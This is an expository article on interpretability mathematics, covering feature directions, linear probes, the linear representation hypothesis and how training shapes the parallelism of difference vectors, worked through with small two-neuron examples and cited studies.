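# Feature Directions and Latent Arithmetic in Small Neural Networks

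## Activation vectors, bases and dot products in a small network

An artificial neural network is a chain of simple calculations that turns an input, such as a picture, into an output, such as a label for it. In the multilayer perceptron, one of the oldest designs, the input is a list of numbers that passes through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the list it receives, and together these numbers form the list for the next layer. The designer chooses the number of layers and neurons. Training then sets the weights, the constants in each neuron's calculation, through small automatic corrections. No one decides what the lists in the middle should mean, and much of interpretability research consists of working out their meaning after training.

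A list of n numbers is also a vector, meaning a point in n-dimensional space or the arrow from the origin to that point. The list (3, 4) is the point three steps along and four up. Latent arithmetic means adding and subtracting the vectors inside a network, entry by entry, in the hope of adding and removing properties of the input. In the best-known example, from networks that give each word a vector, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

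Two neurons are enough to show what such a result presupposes, and the sums fit on paper.

### Reading by rows, writing by columns

A layer of a multilayer perceptron computes

h = ReLU(Wx + b).

Here x is the vector that enters the layer, W is a matrix (a rectangular table) of weights, and b is a vector of constant offsets, called biases. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The result h is the activation vector, which contains the layer's outputs for one input. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, defines a neuron as one coordinate of a layer. Activation vectors lie in the latent space, which has as many dimensions as the layer has neurons (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, explains that researchers usually study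 one layer at a time because, in a network that runs strictly forward, everything later depends on the input only through that layer's vector.

One of two equivalent ways to describe matrix multiplication is by rows, using the dot product. The dot product multiplies matching entries of two vectors and adds the results, so (1, 2) · (3, 4) = 3 + 8 = 11. Entry i of Wx is the dot product of row i of W with x. Among inputs of equal length, the one that points in the same direction as row i therefore activates neuron i most strongly.

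The second description uses columns. If V is the next layer's matrix, Vh is the sum of V's columns, each multiplied by the corresponding entry of h. Neuron i can affect the next layer only by adding column i, scaled by the neuron's output, so column i is the direction that neuron i writes. The lecture slides *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition* (Işık, 2026) use Michael Jordan to illustrate both descriptions. Rows of a first matrix test whether "Michael", "Jordan" and the full name are present, and columns of a second matrix add "plays basketball" to the layer's output vector.

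Suppose an early layer of a picture classifier has one neuron that responds to red and one that responds to loops. "Is red" and "contains a loop" are features, properties of the input that the network may represent. For a certain picture the two neurons output 3 and 2. Let the columns of the next matrix be

f1 = (0.6, 0.8) and f2 = (-0.8, 0.6),

with no bias. The next layer then receives 3 f1 + 2 f2 = (1.8 - 1.6, 2.4 + 1.2) = (0.2, 3.6). Both entries are positive, ReLU changes nothing, and h = (0.2, 3.6). The vectors f1 and f2 are feature directions in this latent space, meaning that activations move along them when a feature grows stronger. Raise the red neuron from 3 to 4, and h moves by exactly f1, to (0.8, 4.4).

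Adding feature vectors gives the network's activations only while both neurons stay above zero. For example, a picture with the loop and no red would give 2 f2 = (-1.6, 1.2), but ReLU would turn this into (0, 1.2), removing the first component.

### Lengths, angles and a second basis

A vector has different coordinates in different bases. A basis is a set of vectors whose weighted sums produce every vector in the space, each in exactly one way. The neuron axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) form one basis, in which h has coordinates 0.2 and 3.6, and f1 and f2 form another, in which h has coordinates 3 and 2. Looking at single neurons would mislead an observer of this network, because the first neuron outputs only 0.2 after the loop's contribution of −1.6 cancels most of red's contribution of 1.8. In some architectures the neuron axes are special and features may line up with them (a privileged basis),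 but the definition of a basis doesn't require this.

The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of its dot product with itself. The norm of h is √13, about 3.61, and f1 and f2 each have norm 1. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by both their norms, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and -1 when they point in opposite directions. The cosine similarity of h and f1 is 3 / 3.61, or about 0.83. Two vectors are orthogonal when their dot product is zero, as with f1 · f2 = -0.48 + 0.48 = 0.

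Dot products now recover what went in. For red, h · f1 = 0.12 + 2.88 = 3, and for the loop, h · f2 = -0.16 + 2.16 = 2. Writing the first of these out shows why it works:

h · f1 = 3 (f1 · f1) + 2 (f2 · f1) = 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.

The recovery depends on two facts, that f1 has length 1 and that f2 is orthogonal to it.

The angle between two feature directions can change without changing what the network computes, though. If we multiply the first neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the network gives the same output for every input, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. But f1 becomes (6, 0.8) and f2 becomes (-8, 0.6), so their cosine similarity goes from 0 to -0.98. The activation vector h is still three times f1 plus two times f2. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes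 a similar distinction between methods: subtracting one average activation vector from another requires no dot product, whereas principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, does.

### The best reader is often a different direction

If f1 stays the same but f2 becomes (1, 0), the same picture gives h = (1.8 + 2, 2.4) = (3.8, 2.4). The dot product with f1 is now 2.28 + 1.92 = 4.2, although the amount of red is still 3. The extra 1.2 comes from the loop, which is active at strength 2 and whose direction has a dot product of 0.6 with f1. This false signal, which one active feature adds to the reading of another, is called interference. Levine gives a milder example with five directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. When two neighbours are active at strength 1, reading either of them gives 1.31 instead of 1.

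The amounts are still recoverable because the new f1 and f2 also form a basis, so 3 and 2 remain the only coefficients that produce h. But f1 no longer works as its own reader. The right reader for red has a dot product of 1 with f1 and 0 with f2. The vector (0, 1.25) meets both conditions, and its dot product with h is 1.25 × 2.4 = 3, the amount of red.

| | f2 = (-0.8, 0.6) | f2 = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
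| h = 3 f1 + 2 f2 | (0.2, 3.6) | (3.8, 2.4) |
| cosine similarity of f1 and f2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| h · f1 (true amount 3) | 3 | 4.2 |
| h · f2 (true amount 2) | 2 | 3.8 |
| exact reader for red | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.25) |
| exact reader for the loop | (-0.8, 0.6) | (1, -0.75) |

The network writes red onto both neurons, but the exact reader for red gives zero weight to the first. The network writes the loop onto the first neuron only, but the exact reader for the loop also subtracts three quarters of the second. A reader's entries depend on both the feature it reads and the other features it has to cancel. The exact reader for red, (0, 1.25), is longer than f1, so random noise of equal size in both neurons produces a quarter more noise in its output than in f1's. If loops are rare and the neurons are noisy, reading with f1 can give a smaller average error.

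Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) build this distinction into their definitions in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Each feature has a representation vector, along which the network writes it, and a probe vector, whose dot product with the activations recovers it. A feature's representation vector must be nearly orthogonal to the other features' probe vectors, but it need not be orthogonal to their representation vectors or close to its own probe vector. In a four-neuron version of one of their constructions, two features have representation vectors (1, 0, 3, 0) and (0, 1, 3, 0), and probe vectors (1, 0, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 0, 3). Each probe vector has a dot product of 1 with its own feature's representation vector and 0 with the other's, so both features are recovered exactly. Yet the two representation vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, while each feature's probe and representation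 vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.1. Garg and colleagues also prove that if all the vectors have length 1 and the readings are nearly exact, each feature's probe and representation vectors nearly coincide and different features are nearly orthogonal, as in the first version of the worked example.

In practice, researchers don't know f1 and f2 in advance, so they usually train a linear probe, a linear classifier that learns to read a feature from labelled activation vectors. The probe takes a dot product with h and classifies the feature as present if the result is above a threshold. With the reader (0, 1.25) and a threshold of 1.5, the picture above scores 3 and is classified as red. A common measure of such a classifier is the AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If two red pictures score 5 and 3 and two non-red pictures score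 4 and 1, the red picture scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

A probe can read a feature well even if its weights don't point along the feature's direction. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe two recording channels, one with a signal of interest plus a heartbeat, the other with the heartbeat alone. The best weights for recovering the signal are (1, -1), equal in size even though the second channel contains none of the signal. In their next example, two classes differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated, and the best weights are (1, 2). The means and covariances they list imply an AUC of about 0.98 for the first channel alone, 0.5 for the second alone, and above 0.999 for the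 weighted combination. To recover the feature's direction, Haufe and colleagues multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the data, which here turns (1, 2) into a multiple of (1, 0), the direction in which the classes differ.

The same thing happens in artificial networks. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) shows that in linear models, rotating the distractor rotates the weight vector but does not change the signal, just as swapping f2 changed the reader for red. According to *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), the weights of linear classifiers accurately predict whether a concept is present but estimate its direction poorly, and vectors that exclude the distractors estimate it better.

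The difference matters when changing a network's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations (steering). Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, collect several reports in which the best vector for predicting behaviour was not the best for controlling it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested a family of directions in language models. In all six main comparisons, and in 59 of 60 layer-by-layer comparisons, the direction that probed a concept best was not the one that steered it best, and the best steering direction lay closer to the plain difference between the two classes' average activation vectors. The two-neuron example would lead one to expect this pattern, although it may have further causes in language models.

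### One hypothesis, two claims

The worked example assumed that the network stores features as directions and adds them up. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that trained networks do this. In the wording that made it popular, from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), each feature has a direction, and when several features are active at once, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

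Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, has since concluded that this wording combines two claims (*Circuits Updates*, 2024). The first is that a feature is one-dimensional, a direction along which only its strength varies. The second is that features combine by addition and scaling, so the vector for two features together is the sum of their individual vectors, and a stronger feature has a longer vector. The red and loop features satisfy both claims.

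Other features satisfy only one of the two claims. Some language models arrange the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions, so the first claim fails for them. The second may still hold, provided that the whole circle can be added to other features without being changed. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which directions carry the cosine of an angle. A value of 0.5 on such a direction stands for 60 degrees. Doubling it gives 1, which stands for 0 degrees rather than a stronger 60 degrees, and doubling again gives 2, which is not the cosine of any angle. The feature has its own direction, so the first claim holds, but the second fails because scaling the value does not strengthen the feature.

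Olah regards the second claim as the deeper one, and latent arithmetic depends on it. Subtracting "man" from "king" removes a shared part only if that part is a separate term in the sum that makes up the "king" vector. But a sum of object vectors doesn't show how the objects are related. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that adding only a duck vector and a capybara vector gives the same result whichever animal is perched on the other.

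Neither claim covers whether features can be read from activations. Garg and colleagues therefore treat it as a separate assumption that linear probes can recover the features, and prove that this assumption is strictly more demanding. Lee and colleagues object that no counterexample can refute the hypothesis in its loose form, "some features are directions", because a defender can always reply that the vague "some" did not include that feature. They want each claim to specify the model, layer, feature and data, and to state whether later layers use the feature or it is merely readable at that layer. The choice of feature alone can determine whether linear probes work well. In one case they review, a network trained on moves of the board game Othello, linear probes reached 62 to 75 per cent accuracy when classifying pieces as black or white, and 99 per cent when classifying them as "mine"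 or "yours".

### Why researchers build networks this small

A researcher who finds a direction for red in a large trained network cannot check it against the network's real features, because no list of them exists. Elhage and colleagues give this as their reason for using synthetic data. They generate input vectors whose entries *are* the features, set how often each feature is active and how heavily errors on it are weighted, and train a small network to compress each vector into a narrow layer and reconstruct it. The feature directions are then the columns of a single matrix. With 20 features and a layer of five neurons, that matrix has only 100 entries, so one can see directly which features overlap and whether the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions (superposition).

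They also remove the ambiguity between readers and writers, because the network must use the same matrix, transposed, for both. In the second version of the worked example, red would then read as 4.2 before any correction, and only a bias and a ReLU at the output could correct the surplus. These choices make a small network easy to interpret but somewhat unlike the networks people use. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" how far their findings generalize to real networks.

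## When vector arithmetic is exact

Olah's claim that features combine by addition has an exact test when there are two features with two values each. Let s be +1 if a picture contains a loop and -1 if it doesn't, and let c be +1 if the picture is red and -1 if it is blue. For each of the four kinds of picture, let z(s,c) be the mean of a layer's activation vectors over all pictures of that kind. The test uses these four points in latent space.

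### Four points, four terms

Whatever the network does, the four means have the form

z(s,c) = m + s a + c b + sc d,

where m, a, b and d are fixed vectors. The constant m is the average of the four points, and it will cancel from every difference below. The vector a carries the part that depends on the loop alone, and b the part that depends on colour alone. The last vector, d, is the interaction vector. It enters with a plus sign when s and c agree and a minus sign when they differ, so it belongs to neither feature separately.

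This form assumes nothing about the network. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, prove that every function of two such features has it. Take one neuron at a time. It has four mean outputs, one for each kind of picture. Over the four pictures, the values of 1, s, c and sc are

(1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, -1, -1), (1, -1, 1, -1) and (1, -1, -1, 1).

These four lists are orthogonal, so the neuron's four mean outputs can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The weights are the neuron's entries in m, a, b and d. Its entry in a is the sum of the two means with a loop minus the sum of the two without, all divided by four. Its entry in d is the sum of the two means where s and c agree minus the sum of the other two, all divided by four.

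The two-neuron network from the previous section shows how an interaction can arise. There, red at strength 3 contributed (1.8, 2.4) and the loop at strength 2 contributed (-1.6, 1.2).

| Picture | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| loop, red | (0.2, 3.6) | (0.2, 3.6) |
| no loop, red | (1.8, 2.4) | (1.8, 2.4) |
| loop, blue | (-1.6, 1.2) | (0, 1.2) |
| no loop, blue | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Before the ReLU, the contributions add, so d is zero. The ReLU changes one entry of one vector, and d becomes (-0.4, 0). It also shifts the loop's vector a from (-0.8, 0.6) to (-0.4, 0.6).

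### The gap in the parallelogram

The loop's difference vector among red pictures is

z(+,+) - z(-,+) = (a + b + d) - (-a + b - d) = 2a + 2d,

and among blue pictures it is

z(+,-) - z(-,-) = (a - b - d) - (-a - b + d) = 2a - 2d.

An analogy uses the red difference vector where the blue one belongs. It starts from a blue picture without a loop, adds what a loop adds to red pictures, and should arrive at a blue picture with a loop. The miss is

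z(+,+) - z(-,+) + z(-,-) - z(+,-) = 4d.

"King" minus "man" plus "woman" has the same form, with royalty as s, sex as c and "queen" as the target. The sum equals "queen" only if d is zero, in which case the four points are the corners of a parallelogram. Predicting any corner from the other three gives an error vector of length 4|d|, where |d| is the norm of d.

In the ReLU example, the miss is (-1.6, 0), the amount the ReLU removed. No input can produce the analogy's result, (-1.6, 1.2), because a ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number.

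### How parallel is parallel enough?

Parallelism is the cosine similarity of the two difference vectors, 2a + 2d and 2a - 2d. Their dot product is 4(|a|² - |d|²), because the cross terms cancel. If a and d are orthogonal, both vectors have length 2√(|a|² + |d|²), and therefore

parallelism = (|a|² - |d|²) / (|a|² + |d|²).

Yang and colleagues call this quantity abstraction, treating a as the signal and d as the noise.

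Suppose |a| = 1 and |d| = 0.5. Then parallelism is 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6, but the analogy barely works. Each difference vector has length √5, about 2.24, so the blue picture without a loop is 2.24 away from the target. Adding the red difference vector still leaves a miss of length 4 × 0.5 = 2.

When the two difference vectors are equally long, the miss as a fraction of the correct step is √(2(1 - parallelism)).

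| Parallelism | Angle between difference vectors | Size of d relative to a | Miss relative to the correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 53° | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.58 | 1 |
| 0 | 90° | 1 | 1.41 |

Below 0.5 the arithmetic does more harm than good. But an analogy test that accepts the nearest stored vector can hide large errors. If b also has length 1 and is orthogonal to a and d, the point reached in the example is a distance of 2 from the correct corner and at least 2.24 from the other three, so a search among the four corners would still return the right answer.

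The formula requires a and d to be orthogonal. If d = a/2 instead, the red difference vector is 3a and the blue one is a. They point in the same direction, so parallelism is 1, but the analogy overshoots by 2a, twice the length of the correct step. Yang and colleagues show that a parallelism of 1 is equivalent to a formal version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which all of a feature's difference vectors must be positive multiples of one vector. Because these multiples can differ, a feature can satisfy the definition while latent arithmetic fails. Yang and colleagues exclude this case from their theory by assuming that a, b and d are mutually orthogonal.

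Scores below 1 also depend on the units of each neuron. Let a = (1, 0) and d = (0, 0.5), which again gives a parallelism of 0.6. Shrinking the second neuron's outputs tenfold, by the harmless rescaling from the previous section, turns d into (0, 0.05) and raises parallelism to 0.995. Enlarging them tenfold instead lowers it to -0.92. An interaction vector of zero stays zero under any such rescaling, so whether the arithmetic is exact does not depend on the units.

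### Training a probe on red and testing it on blue

A linear probe requires less than an analogy does, because it only has to put each activation vector on the correct side of a threshold. Yang and colleagues quantify this in a proposition about a probe that is trained to detect a feature in one context and then applied in another.

In the running example, the probe is the red difference vector scaled to length 1. Before testing, one subtracts from every blue activation vector the midpoint between the two blue means. The blue loop pictures then have a mean of half the blue difference vector u, and the blue pictures without loops have minus half of it. The dot product of u with the probe is |u| times the parallelism p, so the two groups have average scores of +p|u|/2 and -p|u|/2. The probe answers "loop" whenever the score is positive. If the scores within each group roughly follow a Gaussian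 (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ, the error rate is approximately

Φ(-p|u| / 2σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x.

With the earlier values, p = 0.6 and |u| = 2.24, and a noise level of σ = 0.5, the error rate is Φ(-1.34), or 9 per cent. If the parallelism were 1 and everything else stayed the same, it would be 1.3 per cent. At zero parallelism the probe does no better than chance, and at -0.6 it is wrong 91 per cent of the time, because the loop moves blue pictures in the direction that indicates "no loop" among red ones. The AUC among blue pictures at p = 0.6 is 0.97. The probe can therefore work quite well even when the geometry makes the analogy nearly useless, so a probe that transfers well is weak evidence that the arithmetic is exact.

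The proposition holds |u| and σ fixed, so a representation with lower parallelism could still have a smaller error if its blue groups were better separated. In a deep ReLU network that Yang and colleagues trained on synthetic data, the transfer error fell as parallelism rose, and the formula approximated the error well. *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025) found that models with higher parallelism tended to do better outside their training distribution on a shape-recognition task. However, models trained on data with lower mutual information (a measure of statistical dependence) also tended to have higher parallelism, so the correlation alone cannot show that parallelism caused the better performance.

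Without subtracting the blue midpoint, a probe trained on red pictures can fail on blue ones even when the analogy is exact. Suppose there is no interaction, with a = (1, 0) and b = (0.8, 0.6). Leaving out the constant m, red pictures have a first coordinate of 1.8 with a loop and -0.2 without, so a probe trained on them puts its threshold at 0.8. Blue pictures have 0.2 with a loop and -1.8 without. Both values are below the threshold, so the probe always outputs "no loop". Its accuracy is at chance on an equal mix of blue pictures, even though parallelism is 1. Subtracting the blue midpoint fixes this but requires data from the new context. The accuracy of a transferred probe is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where its threshold came from.

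### The parallelism score in neuroscience

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) first used this kind of score in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recording 1,378 neurons in two monkeys during a task with hidden rules. On each trial a monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials the rules changed without warning, so a monkey could not tell from any single image which set of rules, which the researchers call the context, was in effect.

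Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to split eight conditions into two groups of four. Each split is a possible binary feature. Bernardi and colleagues computed ordinary decoding accuracy for every split by training a linear classifier on some trials from all eight conditions and testing it on other trials from the same conditions. They then made the test harder by training on three conditions from each group and testing on the remaining condition from each. They called the accuracy on this harder test cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP).

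To compute their parallelism score, they paired each condition in one group with a condition in the other, which gave four difference vectors. They averaged the cosine similarities among these vectors and took the highest average over all 24 possible pairings. Taking the highest raises the score even for random data, so they compared it with scores from shuffled data. They also standardized every neuron's firing rate first, which removes the dependence on units described above.

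In the second after an image appeared, a linear classifier trained on all the conditions could decode the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90 per cent accuracy. CCGP for context was at chance, so the decoding did not generalize to conditions left out of training. Just before the image appeared, CCGP for context was above chance in all three recorded regions.

Bernardi and colleagues also connect the geometry to behaviour. When the monkeys made errors, CCGP for context fell by 0.07 to 0.11 in all three regions, and ordinary decoding accuracy fell by 0.05 to 0.07. Only the drops in CCGP were significant, but this overstates the contrast, because decoding accuracy fell nearly as much in two of the regions and its estimates were about three times as uncertain.

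They found a similar separation in a small multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, trained to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 by whether they were odd or even and whether they were above 4. Linear classifiers could decode all 35 splits of the digits into two groups of four from the second hidden layer, with accuracy close to 1. Only the two trained splits, parity and size, had CCGP and parallelism significantly above the random baselines. A successful probe for another split, such as {1, 2, 5, 8} against the rest, would therefore have revealed very little about the structure that training had produced.

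Bernardi and colleagues point out that CCGP can also be low when the difference vectors are parallel. This can happen if the test conditions lie much closer together than the training conditions, if the features' directions are not orthogonal, or if the noise is stretched in a direction that tilts the classifier. In *Neural population geometry* (2021), a review of such methods, Chung and Abbott stress that a representation can have this abstract form without discarding information about other variables. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) applies all three measures to language models, again with eight conditions and 35 splits.

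### Four claims about one feature

Four claims about a feature such as the loop can each hold without the others, though they are easy to confuse: a linear probe can read the feature, its difference vectors are parallel, its direction is orthogonal to those of other features, and adding its vector changes the network's output as intended.

For a readable feature whose difference vectors are not parallel, let a = (0, 1), b = (0, 0) and d = (1, 0). Apart from a constant, the four means are the corners of a square:

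| | Loop | No loop | Difference vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 1) | (-1, -1) | (2, 2) |
| Blue | (-1, 1) | (1, -1) | (-2, 2) |

The second neuron alone is enough to identify the loop without error. But the difference vectors have a dot product of -4 + 4 = 0, so parallelism is zero, and a probe trained on red pictures assigns a score of exactly 0 to both blue means. Doubling d to (2, 0) lowers parallelism to -0.6 and makes the probe trained on red pictures misclassify both blue means, but the second neuron is still enough to identify the loop perfectly. Lengthening d further would not affect the second neuron either, so a probe trained on all four kinds of picture can be highly accurate however large the interaction is.

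Parallel difference vectors do not guarantee that a threshold can read out the feature. Suppose a single neuron outputs 3 for red pictures with a loop, 1 for red without, -1 for blue with a loop and -3 for blue without. The loop always adds 2, so parallelism is 1 and the analogy is exact. Yet no threshold separates the loop outputs, 3 and -1, from the others, 1 and -3, because colour changes the output by 4 and the loop changes it by only 2.

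Vector arithmetic can be exact even when a and b are not orthogonal, because the analogy depends only on d. In the case where the probe's threshold failed, the loop and colour directions had a cosine similarity of 0.8, and the arithmetic was still exact. A large d makes every analogy fail, even if a and b are orthogonal. Orthogonality is useful for a different reason: it makes simple readers work and lets thresholds carry over between contexts.

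The effect on the output depends on the later layers. If d is zero, adding 2a to the mean vector for blue pictures without loops gives exactly the mean for blue pictures with loops, so the later layers must produce the same output for both. But the vectors for individual pictures scatter around those means, and an edited vector may fall where no real picture's vector does. The later layers may also give no weight to the direction a, in which case adding the feature has no effect on the output, even if it is perfectly parallel.

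An edit can also succeed without parallelism. In the square above, suppose the next layer uses only the second neuron. Adding the red difference vector (2, 2) to the blue mean without a loop, (1, -1), gives (3, 1), and the next layer detects a loop. The real blue pictures with loops are centred on (-1, 1), four units away. An experimenter has to check where the edited vector lands, as well as what the network outputs, to tell this case from true vector arithmetic.

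## How training makes difference vectors parallel

How parallel a feature's difference vectors are depends on the signal vector a and the interaction vector d. The examples so far assumed values for both, but in a trained network they result from gradually adjusting the weights. Yang and colleagues solve this process exactly for a very simple network. Their solution shows how the data, the labels, the initial weights and the number of layers affect parallelism.

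### Signal and interaction grow separately

The network has one hidden layer and no ReLU, so it is linear. It computes the hidden vector z = Wx and then the prediction Rz, where R is the readout matrix. Training reduces the squared error of the predictions plus a penalty on large entries in R. A larger constant γ makes this penalty weaker.

The data contain equal numbers of the four kinds of picture. Every function of two binary features has the four-term form, so the inputs and the targets (the correct outputs) have their own signal and interaction vectors.

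Two assumptions make the training solvable. First, the readout R is always the best possible for the current hidden layer, as if R learned infinitely faster than W. Second, there is a symmetry in which swapping "loop" and "no loop" everywhere, or "red" and "blue", leaves the dot products among the inputs unchanged, as well as those among the targets and among the initial hidden vectors. A wide layer with random initial weights approximately satisfies the condition on the initial hidden vectors. The symmetry makes m, a, b and d orthogonal to one another, and they stay orthogonal throughout training.

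Each part then grows on its own. Let q be the strength of one part in the hidden layer, meaning the squared length of its vector up to a constant factor. Let qx and qy be the strengths of the same part in the inputs and the targets. Over training time t,

dq/dt = 2γ q qx qy / (1 + γq)².

The signal and the interaction each follow this equation with their own three strengths, and neither affects the other. The factor q makes each part grow in proportion to its current strength, at least at first, and a part that starts at zero stays at zero. The product qx qy means that a part grows only if both the inputs and the targets contain it. The denominator slows the growth of a part that is already strong, because the readout can then fit the targets with small weights and further growth helps little.

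### Where parallelism ends up

Late in training, γq is much larger than 1 and the equation simplifies to dq/dt ≈ 2 qx qy / (γq). Its solution is q ≈ √(4 qx qy t / γ), which grows with the square root of time. Dividing the interaction's strength by the signal's cancels both t and γ and leaves √(νx νy). Here νx is interaction strength over signal strength in the inputs, and νy is the same ratio in the targets. Parallelism is (1 - ν) / (1 + ν) for a layer whose own ratio is ν, so its final value is

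(1 - √(νx νy)) / (1 + √(νx νy)).

Suppose νx = 0.25 and νy = 0.04. The inputs then have a parallelism of 0.6 and the targets 0.92. The square root of 0.25 × 0.04 is 0.1, so the hidden layer ends with a parallelism of 0.9 / 1.1, or about 0.82. Even at this high value, an analogy in this layer would miss by about 60 per cent of the length of the correct step.

If νy = 0, the formula gives exactly 1 for any inputs. Yang and colleagues point out that ordinary labels often meet this condition, for instance when one output indicates whether there is a loop and another whether the picture is red. The growth equation shows how the network reaches this value. When the targets have no interaction, the interaction in the hidden layer stays at the size set by the random initial weights, while the signal grows without limit. An analogy therefore misses by the same distance throughout training, and the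 error shrinks only relative to the growing step.

The format of the labels can matter as much as their content. Suppose the network has four outputs for the same pictures, one for each kind of picture, and the target is 1 for the correct kind and 0 for the others. The loop's difference vectors in the targets are then (1, -1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, -1), which are orthogonal, so νy = 1. With νx = 0.25, the law gives 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33. Training would therefore make the loop's difference vectors less parallel than they were in the inputs, even though these labels also specify both features completely.

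### Initial weights and depth

The law describes the end of an infinitely long training run. A network can stay far above its final value for most of a realistic run. While γq is small, each part grows exponentially, so the part with the larger product qx qy becomes much larger than the other. Later, the signal's growth slows and the interaction catches up.

In the first example, the signal's product qx qy is 100 times the interaction's. Suppose both parts start with γq at one millionth and the signal takes time T to reach γq = 1. At time T the interaction has hardly grown, and parallelism is above 0.99999. At 100T the interaction also reaches γq = 1, but the signal has reached 55 and parallelism is still 0.96. At 1,000T parallelism is 0.84, slightly above its final value of 0.82.

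Yang and colleagues prove that the highest parallelism reached during training approaches 1 as the initial weights shrink, provided that νx νy is below 1 and the network starts below its final value. The time parallelism spends near 1 also grows without limit. With very large initial weights, parallelism never exceeds its final value. Parallelism close to 1 in a trained network may therefore reflect small initial weights and when training stopped, and longer training could lower it.

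With more hidden layers and equal growth in every layer, the final ratio ν changes by the same factor at each step from the inputs through the hidden layers to the targets. With three hidden layers and the values above, ν goes from 0.25 to 0.158, 0.1, 0.063 and 0.04, so parallelism rises from 0.6 to 0.73, 0.82, 0.88 and 0.92. As the network gets deeper, the ratio in the last hidden layer gets closer to that of the targets, which increases parallelism only if the targets are more parallel than the inputs.

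| Hidden layers (νx = 0.25) | Final parallelism, νy = 0.04 | Final parallelism, νy = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| Targets themselves | 0.92 | 0 |

Yang and colleagues tested these predictions outside the linear setting by training small ResNets, image networks in which each block adds its output to its input. The task used 4,000 computer-generated pictures of red or blue cubes and spheres, with random backgrounds, sizes and orientations. Over 20 runs per setting, the highest parallelism reached in the last layer was lower when the initial weights were larger. Final parallelism was higher in networks with more blocks, over a range of two to eight, and within the eight-block networks it rose from block to block. In another convolutional network, parallelism rose, then fell and levelled off well below 1. These tests confirm the direction of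 each effect but not the formulas.

They also looked for the depth effect in recordings from macaques. The animals saw four kinds of object (boats, tables, fruits and animals), and the features "has limbs" and "is natural" replaced the loop and colour of the running example. Parallelism for both features was about 0.68 higher in the inferior temporal cortex than in V4, an earlier visual area. Probes trained in one context and tested in the other were right 60 and 66 per cent of the time in the inferior temporal cortex, against 37 and 39 per cent in V4. Four categories is a small sample, and the theory covers only one way such a hierarchy could arise.

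### What the activation function takes away

An activation function (the function a layer applies to each neuron, such as ReLU) can reduce parallelism. In the two-neuron network, the ReLU changes only one entry, but this lowers the parallelism from 1 to 0.6.

The cause is easiest to see in a single neuron whose inputs are centred on zero. Let the loop contribute u or -u and colour v or -v, so that the neuron receives u + v, -u + v, u - v or -u - v. If it applies a function f, its entry in the interaction vector is

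[f(u + v) - f(-u + v) - f(u - v) + f(-u - v)] / 4.

The four terms cancel for any odd function, meaning one with f(-x) = -f(x). Tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at -1 and 1, is odd, so it adds no interaction here. ReLU is x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 part is odd and cancels, but the |x|/2 part leaves (|u + v| - |u - v|) / 4.

In a very wide layer where u and v vary independently across neurons with the same Gaussian distribution, the ReLU reduces the cosine similarity between the difference vectors from 1 to 0.47. An odd function such as Tanh would keep them parallel, but only because the inputs are centred. If each neuron had a constant offset, the vectors would no longer be parallel after Tanh either.

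Yang and colleagues prove a general version for infinitely wide layers that satisfy the symmetry assumption. Parallelism after the activation function equals parallelism before it, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. The proof covers the S-shaped function erf and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a constant between 0 and 1, as well as ordinary ReLU, where that constant is zero. The next weight matrix can restore lost parallelism by giving no weight to the direction of an interaction, which removes it. But researchers are more likely to find exact arithmetic before the activation function than after it.

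They tested this in two large transformers, networks in which each block in a sequence adds to a running vector. They replaced GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, with a linear function in a single block and measured the running vector after that block. In DINOv3, an image model with 24 blocks, they repeated this for each block, using the red and blue cubes and spheres. Parallelism for shape rose or stayed the same in every case.

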